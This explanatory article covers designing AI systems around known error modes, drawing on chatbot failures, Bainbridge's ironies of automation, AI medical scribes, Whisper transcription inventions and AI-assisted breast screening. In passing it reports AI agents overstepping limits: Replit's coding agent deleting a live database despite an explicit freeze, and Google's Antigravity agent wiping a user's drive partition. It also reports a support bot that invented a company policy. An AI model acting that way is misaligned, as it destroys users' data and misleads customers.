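# Designing AI systems around their known errors

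## How automated systems fail and what a designer can do about it

Automated systems do work that people once did, such as transcribing a conversation, reading a scan, answering a customer or steering a car. All of them make mistakes, many of which recur under conditions that a designer can describe before anyone uses the system. Designing around known errors means deciding in advance whether the system will handle an error by holding back its output, warning the user, passing the case to a person or letting someone undo the result. Engineers of industrial plants and aircraft worked on this problem for decades before language models existed. People who never trained to supervise a machine now face it too when they use generative AI, which composes new text, images or code.

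New York City's MyCity chatbot failed in a way its designers could have foreseen. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that reporters from two newsrooms tested it in 2024 and got confident advice to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The city kept the bot online. Adams conceded that it had problems but argued that it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials corrected some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer, and added a notice telling users not to treat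 its answers as legal or professional advice. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

By 2023 it was common knowledge that language models write plausible text whether or not they have the right rule available. City rules are exact, and business owners ask about them because they don't know the answer. The bot was meant to explain legal rules, but it carried a notice telling users not to rely on it for legal advice, which left those owners with nothing useful to do.

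MyCity's false legal advice is an error mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong under conditions that someone can describe. Here the condition was a question about a specific rule. The bot had no human fallback, meaning that no person was assigned to decide or act when the system was unreliable. A shopkeeper who followed its advice on tips would show overreliance, which is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. If the shopkeeper had known the correct rule and dropped it because the bot disagreed, that would be automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. MyCity also sounded equally sure of everything, whereas a system with good calibration states confidence that matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers that such a system gives with 90% confidence are correct.

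### Wrong answers that look right

Ordinary software often fails visibly, with a crash or an empty field. A generative model produces right and wrong answers by the same process and in the same fluent prose, so the wording offers little help in telling them apart. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, uses the term "background errors" for mistakes that neither the user nor the system detects.

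Software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings made an unusually obvious error in Heber City, Utah, when it wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) explains that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the program had taken the film's dialogue for part of the incident. A version of the story in the AI Incident Database involves a different Utah department and a Harry Potter film, and the man telling it says that the draft otherwise looked as if an officer had written it. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant says the episode taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts. Anyone would notice an officer turning into a frog, but if the television had been showing a police drama, the software might have added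 a threat or a confession, and the report would still have seemed plausible.

The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a study of 695 documented incidents with AI systems. In 152 of the incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people, and in most of those the error was in a finished output that looked like a correct one. The counts can't show how common such errors are in use, because public databases hold only what somebody noticed and reported, which probably leaves out the best-hidden errors.

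Fluent text also misleads because it used to imply that someone had checked the facts. A full citation once suggested that someone had looked the work up, and a reply from a company's support address suggested that any policy it cited was real. The support bot of Cursor, a maker of programming software, explained a login fault by citing a one-device rule that did not exist. Customers took the reply for an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Courts, regulators and insurers have begun to make businesses pay for invented answers that sound like policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

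### The designer's options, in order

The work starts with finding the error mode. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes doing this on paper, before anyone builds the system. The analyst draws a diagram of who does what, marks every point where information passes between person and machine, and asks the same questions at each. How often is the output acceptable, and for which groups of cases? Do the bad outputs have a pattern? Does the same input give the same output twice, and does a small change in the input change the output a lot? How does the system report its confidence? What happens near the edge of the conditions it was designed for? The analyst then traces the causes and effects of each failure. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method only on an imaginary air traffic system,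 so nobody yet knows whether it finds more than ordinary testing would. For MyCity, even ordinary testing might have been enough, by checking its answers to a few hundred common questions against answers from the city's lawyers.

Once a designer knows how a system fails, the easiest remedy is often to prevent the error by narrowing what the system does. A city chatbot, for example, could quote the official page for a rule instead of paraphrasing it. Restrictions added after a failure tend to be broad. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent much of a two-hour session declaring its love for a journalist, the company capped the length of conversations for everyone. Prevention also fails when the restriction is only another instruction. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although the user had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prohibition in a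 prompt is only one request among several, and that a real boundary has to remove the system's ability to act.

When designers can't prevent an error, they may still be able to give users a useful warning. In an example from Google's guide, a tool that can't predict next year's flight prices should display a message that it lacks the data and suggest trying again in a month. Such a message helps because it appears only when the system is unsure. MyCity's notice covered right and wrong answers alike, so users couldn't tell from it which ones to check.

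When doubt remains and the stakes justify the expense, the system can pass the case to a person. A California law requires a version of this. From 1 January 2027, a business whose customer asks for a human must try to provide one within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says a scheduled callback must come within one business day. Google PAIR points out that the person who takes over also has to know what is going on, what to do next and how to do it. The designer has to supply that information.

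A person may also miss the error, which is a reason to make actions reversible. An action can be undone only if the data needed to reverse it still exists. While clearing a single project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. To prevent this loss, the designer would have had to forbid that command beforehand or replace it with one that moves files to a holding area.

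The last option is to learn from the result by collecting corrections and complaints and using them to change the system. This works for errors that users notice, but background errors draw no complaints, so a low complaint rate may mean only that the wrong answers are convincing. The guide therefore recommends a dedicated testing process to look for background errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Several of these options rely on a person staying alert and competent while a machine does most of the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard. Her examples came from chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions.

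Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove him. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers who automate everything they can also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are watching the system and taking over when it fails. The operator gets these tasks whether or not people do them well, and often nobody has thought about how to support them.

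Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can change a process's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become a novice again. Something has probably also gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so he has to handle it without the extra skill and lighter workload it requires.

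An operator's knowledge also fades with disuse, because people retrieve best what they use often and learn a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The operator also lacks a current understanding of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

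Operators cannot reliably watch a system for long and call an expert when something looks wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. So an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

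Bainbridge's most serious point applies even to an operator who never tires. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is a weak standard for accepting them.

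Her remedies are practical but partial. Automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Operators should control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined. Because the most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, they may need the most spending on training. She rejected the popular idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cited,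 operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the machine.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on cases from industry, and parts of its argument apply to newer systems better than others. Time pressure is less of a problem for a clerk who checks a chatbot's draft, because there is no process going out of control, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Fading skill, wandering attention and the difficulty of judging a system that usually does better than its checker still apply to the clerk. They also apply to a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions one after another, where the decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue.

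Cars are the clearest example of the sudden takeover problem. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Level 2 requires the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Level 3 creates the cold start problem she described.

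### Use, misuse and disuse

How much people rely on a machine depends on more than how good it is. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that researchers still use to describe how reliance goes wrong. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence this decision, but it is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped.

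The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for a day or more until it ran aground. A Tesla driver who died in a collision with a lorry had used the car's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Experiments on doctors who receive AI advice have found automation bias among trained professionals too.

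As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes this argument for cars. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one traffic situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 situations it raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real. A driver who learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to experience. The designer can make it less sensitive, which reduces false positives (harmless cases flagged) but increases false negatives (dangerous cases let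 through). No setting eliminates both.

The same flaw can lead people to rely on a system too little or too much. Larwood and colleagues imagine a control tower where an AI system recommends a landing order that the controller can't understand in the time available. After a few such episodes, the controller may ignore the system altogether or accept its recommendations without understanding them. A designer can address both problems by making the recommendations quick to understand, whereas training people to trust the system more, or less, would address only one.

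Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, describes designers and managers introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Bainbridge made the same complaint about leftover tasks. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

### When to pass a case to a person

Deferral means passing a case from the system to a person, usually when a score crosses a threshold. A designer can calculate the threshold from four quantities: p, the chance that the system's output is right; L, the cost of an uncaught error; h, the cost of a human review; and r, the chance that the result is still wrong after review.

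If the output goes out unreviewed, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With a review, the cost is h for the reviewer's time plus rL for the errors that remain. Automating is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < h + rL.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule: automate when

p > 1 − r − h/L.

Suppose an uncaught error costs 500, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. If p is the probability that the system is correct, the threshold for automating a case is 1 − 0.02 − 5/500 = 0.97. A case with p = 0.98 has an expected cost of 10 if automated and 15 if reviewed, so it should be automated. At p = 0.95, the expected cost of automation is 25 and review still costs 15, so a person should review it.

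Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above 1 − r, because beyond that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the system. Even with L at 50,000, the threshold stays just under 0.98. Sending every important case to a human is therefore a poor policy wherever the human is less accurate than the system.

The rule also needs accurate inputs. If a system reports 98% confidence on cases that it gets right only 95% of the time, the rule will exempt those cases from the review they need, which is why calibration matters so much to a designer. The reviewer's error rate, r, is even harder to estimate. The formula treats it as fixed, but Bainbridge's argument implies that it depends on the system, because reviewers become less alert as errors become rarer.

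In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks all 10,000 of a system's outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors. The company then installs a system that gets only 0.5% wrong. The reviewer now sees an error once in 200 outputs instead of once in 50, pays less attention, and catches 20% of the errors.

| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 200 | 120 | 80 |
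| Better system | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The upgrade cut errors from 200 to 50, but the number that escaped review only halved, from 80 to 40, because the reviewer caught 20% of them instead of 60%. The upgrade was still worth making, since even with no reviewer only 50 errors would have escaped. However, a manager who assumed the reviewer would still catch 60% would have expected 20 escapes, half the actual number.

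Reviewing every output also now costs more than it saves. At 5 per review, the total is 50,000. With the older system, that prevented 120 errors worth 60,000, but with the better one it prevents only 10 errors worth 5,000. The company could drop the review or limit it to the outputs the system is least certain about. Suppose the system's confidence scores are good enough that the 500 least certain outputs contain 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who sees only those outputs encounters an error about once in every 17, far more often than when reviewing everything from either system, and nobody has to plant false errors. If that brings the catch rate back to 60%, the reviewer stops 18 errors at a cost of 2,500, and 32 escape.

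## Medical transcription that invents sentences

Sending reviewers the least reliable outputs works only if the designer knows which ones those are. Medical transcription is a good case for learning how to identify them, because testers can compare the text with the recording. A speech-to-text model turns sound into words. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that England's health service uses 27 different scribes.

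### What Whisper added to recordings

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. The following spring, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 audio clips from 437 speakers through it for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). The clips came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and with a control group. The clips averaged ten seconds, and each already had a human transcript.

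The researchers ran the same audio through Whisper in April and again in May so they could find invented text without reading everything. Words that Whisper had transcribed correctly usually stayed the same, while invented words tended to change. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl in April, and about sticks dipped in egg wash in May.

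This method found inventions in 187 pieces of audio, and on average 1.4% of transcripts contained one. That is probably an undercount, because the method would have missed any invention that was identical in both months. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some described violence, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or sending the reader to a website.

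These figures describe the service in spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 pieces that December, after an update, only 12 still produced inventions. They also ran the same pieces through five competitors' services, found no inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those pieces because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't reveal audio on which only a competitor fails. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, tested four newer models from other developers on files that should have produced no text. The models produced text for 25% to 36% of the files.

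### Testing by speaker and by sound

Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the audio pieces overall, with a rate of 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The gap remained among speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses were a likely reason. About 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, against 15% for the control group, and a larger voiceless share predicted more inventions even after the researchers accounted for aphasia.

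After testing by subgroup to find who is at risk, a designer can test by input condition to find something to change. The obvious next test is audio with no speech in it. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a later version, Whisper large-v3, which wrote text for 40.3% of the inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same version wrote text 87% of the time on another collection of non-speech sounds. The type of sound evidently matters a great deal, so a scribe's designer should test with audio from a clinic, such as typing, a running tap, or the silence while a nurse takes a blood pressure.

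A low error rate per piece of audio can still mean a high rate per consultation. A ten-minute consultation contains sixty ten-second pieces. If each had a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be 1 − 0.986⁶⁰, or about 57%. At the same error rate, a test of 100 pieces would find no inventions about one time in four, so a designer who tests only 100 pieces from each subgroup will learn little about any of them.

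### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

A scribe can also introduce errors when its language model turns the transcript into a note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. The material included recorded British consultations with actors as patients, American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Language models searched the notes for errors, and two models from different companies were then told to reject every suspected error for which they could defend a rejection. They rejected about nine in ten, which left 618 findings.

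Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded, many of which a linked patient record might have prevented. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In a chest-pain case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs.

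In blind checks of small samples, one doctor upheld 20 of 21 findings and another clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also accepted every suspected error that the models had rejected, which suggests that the models were strict. To measure the effect of this strictness, Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, asking one of the models whether a reasonable reviewer would want each error corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's error rate without knowing what the vendor counted as an error.

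Other evaluations used human judges. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, some of whom worked for the vendor Tortus AI, had 50 doctors review 12,999 sentences of model-written notes. In Ontario, evaluators tested 20 AI scribes on simulated visits before the province recommended them to doctors in 2024. The Auditor General of Ontario later criticised that process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), and Canadian HR Reporter gives the results in *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

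| Evaluation | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 9 of 20 scribes | 17 of 20 scribes missed mental-health details |
| Fox and colleagues | 29.3% of verified findings | 23.1% of verified findings |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they count different things (sentences, scribes that failed at least once, and findings). Ontario's test also found that 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The province still gave accuracy a relatively low weight when it scored the vendors, according to CP24 (2026).

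Omissions are probably more common than fabrications, although Fox and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite. In three earlier audits with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues' models upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications, because it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that an invented one was true. If the models had upheld suspected errors at equal rates, omissions would have been the largest class.

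### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team that has a list of failures still has to decide which to fix first. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers developed in the mid-twentieth century for military equipment, does this with three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the consequences would be, and frequency is how often the failure happens. Detectability runs backwards, so that 10 means almost nobody would notice the failure before it did harm. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number:

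risk priority = severity × frequency × detectability.

In a made-up example, a team rates invented text at 9 × 3 × 6 = 162, an omitted symptom at 7 × 6 × 8 = 336, and words credited to the wrong speaker at 8 × 3 × 7 = 168. The omission ranks first despite having the lowest severity, because it is common and nothing in the transcript shows that something is missing. The team then records what triggers each failure and what to do about it.

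| Failure | Trigger | Who could notice | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text | Silence, noise, an inaudible answer, a blank field in the template | The doctor while signing; the patient, if the text reaches a letter | Filter out silence, leave unknown fields blank, link each line to the audio |
| Omitted symptom | A symptom mentioned in passing, or information that nobody says aloud | The doctor, from memory; the patient, if they see the note | List the facts in the transcript and check each against the note |
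| Wrong speaker | Overlapping voices, a relative in the room, talk about an earlier doctor's advice | Someone who was in the room | Label the speakers, and ask the doctor to confirm when the label is uncertain |

Multiplying the ratings can mislead. A rare, fatal failure rated 10 × 2 × 5 gets the same 100 as a trivial, constant one rated 2 × 10 × 5, so a team should look at every high-severity failure whatever its total. The ratings also depend on who gives them. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced language models graded how much the same clinical details mattered. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.66 with a written rubric, though that test used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A team should therefore write down what a severity of 7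 means before it rates anything.

Detectability is the hardest to rate because it varies even within one type of error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). Any doctor would spot that. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and a tired doctor could easily sign that note. "Wrong drug name" should therefore be at least two entries in the analysis, one for nonsense and one for real drugs that the patient could plausibly take.

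Design guidebooks can help a team fill in the list. Google PAIR suggests sorting errors by their source, such as the training data, the user's input or a conflict between two systems, and treating the risk as higher when the user is short of time or attention. Microsoft's HAX (human-AI experience) Toolkit uses 18 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues, grouped by stage of use: at the start, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. The team still has to test its system to find out how often each error occurs.

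### What each safeguard misses

A silence filter is a small program that finds the stretches of audio containing speech and passes only those to the transcriber. This removes the input on which Whisper does worst, but many inventions would get through. In Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, the pieces with inventions were 29% voiceless on average, compared with 26% for the rest, so most of the audio in the pieces with inventions was speech. A filter can also cut off a faint or halting voice, and the same patients would then have words left out of their transcripts instead of invented. It also has no effect on errors the language model makes when writing the note. One of the three scribes in *One note in three* received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes still contained a verified failure.

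Developers have also tried to repair the transcriber or clean up its output. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced inventions on non-speech audio by more than 80%. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it ran, which lowered the rate of inventions from 87% to 27% but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled the phrases that Whisper invents most often, so that software can delete them. This filter misses invented sentences that aren't on the list and may delete a listed phrase that someone really said.

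Keeping the audio allows a doctor to settle a dispute and an investigator to work out what went wrong. It also lets the designer repeat Koenecke and colleagues' method of transcribing twice and flagging the differences. But a stored recording doesn't alert anyone to an error, and the clinic has to protect the intimate conversations it contains. It also misses anything that nobody said aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories, and only 10 of 2,160 items were missing. Another 36 were wrong, including several drug names and dates of birth.

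Linking each line of the note to the matching moment in the recording makes checking much faster, and a line with no matching moment is immediately suspect. The links don't reveal omitted symptoms, because those have no line in the note. A link can also lead to words that the scribe transcribed correctly but misinterpreted. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two scribes recorded the splint as applied. A doctor who clicked the link and heard only the first few words would have thought the note was right.

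Clinician sign-off is the last safeguard when the others fail. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation doesn't count as a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summary. Fortune (2025) covered a British case in which a false AI-written diagnosis entered a patient's record although the rules required a clinician to check it first. Ontario's auditor recommended that doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Such a confirmation proves only that someone clicked a button, so it doesn't show whether doctors catch the errors in the notes they review. A better sign-off screen would prompt doctors to check the parts of the note where errors are most common. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medication, any claimed examination, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor said aloud, and plans that the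 note describes as already carried out.

### Failures that nobody imagined

One objection to all this planning is that a team can rate only the failures it has thought of. *One note in three* offers some support for this. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps for scribes, and 18.3% of the resulting notes contained a verified failure. Of the notes from recorded British consultations, which nobody had written as traps, 43.4% did. The two sets differ in other ways, but the traps clearly didn't cover everything that can go wrong in ordinary talk. The splint that the clinician took back didn't fit any category in the researchers' scheme, which was drawn from published lists of scribe errors.

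Studying incident records is one way to learn about failures that happened, whether or not anyone predicted them. Wang and colleagues argue that exercises in imagining harm give designers a procedure but no documented cases to learn from. They sorted their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, such as an agent acting beyond what its user thought they had delegated, or a failed handoff to a person. They then checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fit the 12 modes.

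That suggests a list of broad categories can be fairly complete, but the categories are too general to test from. "The note contains something that didn't happen" covers the splint, yet few people reading it would think to test a scribe on instructions that a doctor withdraws. Incident records are useful here mainly for their details, and a team can turn each new case into a test that every later version has to pass.

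Monitoring after release supplies those cases. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) because patients had reported scribe errors in their records. Stanciuc describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition that the test had ruled out. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes another patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Google PAIR's guide recommends deciding in advance which channels to watch for such reports, including customer service, social media and surveys. A scribe's maker would need to add patients to that list, since they may never deal with the company.

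Patients can easily fail to report errors such as an omitted symptom, so hospitals also need to check notes that nobody has complained about. NHS England already tells organisations that adopt AI scribes to get error rates from the supplier and audit the notes continually.

Doing this by hand is slow, and automated checkers also tend to miss omissions. The companion paper by Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how well the models told them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version that found the most omissions caught 36.9% of the notes with one and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete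 notes. Because even this version missed most of the notes with omissions, a hospital that wants to know its omission rate needs people to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings.

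## Breast screening that routes scans by AI risk score

Many European breast-screening programmes have every scan read twice. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, a set of four breast X-rays. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that about six in every 1,000 women screened were found to have cancer.

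The second reader catches many cancers that the first one misses. In a Danish region, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and double reading raised it to 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Some cancers get past both readers and are found before the woman's next screening. These interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than the cancers that screening finds. Double reading also takes twice the reading time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A reliable risk score could show where a second reading, or even a first, adds little.

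### Three ways to use the score

In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, two radiologists still read each scan. Software from the company Vara scored how suspicious each scan looked and applied two cut-offs. It tagged the least suspicious scans, a little under 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The most suspicious 1.5% could set off an alert called the safety net. The rest carried no label because their scores fell between the cut-offs.

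The radiologist read each scan before any alert appeared. The software showed a warning only if she judged a scan unsuspicious that it had rated highly suspicious. It then marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. If the warning had come first, she might have recalled a woman merely because the software had marked something, or looked at the mark and neglected the rest of the breast. She might also have learned that scans without a warning were probably fine, and read nearly all scans less carefully. Because the warning came after her decision, she could not infer anything from its absence while reading the scan.

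At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. In that group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert, but the alert appeared for only 2,233. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of those, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 15% of recalls in the whole study. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some.

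The "normal" tag had no such protection, because radiologists saw it before they began reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on an unlabelled one. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans. Colleagues working without the software found 25 among 107,164 scans that it had classed as normal, which is nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made readers less careful, but the numbers are small, and readers who saw the tag recalled slightly more of these women.

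Sweden's MASAI trial used one radiologist instead of the usual two to read most scans. Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software failed to analyse scans for 342 women, and those scans went to ordinary double reading.

MASAI's readers saw the score before they looked at the scan. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious regions after finishing their own reading. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted the score to bias the readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. They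 also told readers to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false. The readers recalled only 39% of that group, so they evidently didn't follow the score blindly.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) went further in Córdoba, Spain, and tested a workflow in which no human reads the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The scans of all 31,301 women also went through standard double reading, so the study did not rely on the software to clear anyone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the detection, recall and workload results, and ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) gives the number of missed cancers.

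| | PRAIM | MASAI | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.7 and 6.7 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Women recalled, without and with AI | 3.8% and 3.7% | 1.9% and 2.1% | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| Change in number of readings | None, as both readers stayed | 44.2% fewer | 63.6% fewer |
| Missed cancers, without and with AI | Awaiting follow-up | 1.76 and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 | 54 and 11 |

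These columns can't show which design is best. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials but advised against using the result, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

For every 10,000 women screened in Córdoba, the AI workflow found about 10 more cancers but also recalled about 70 more women. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Neither rate changed significantly with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, and radiologists still had 65.5% fewer of those readings to do.

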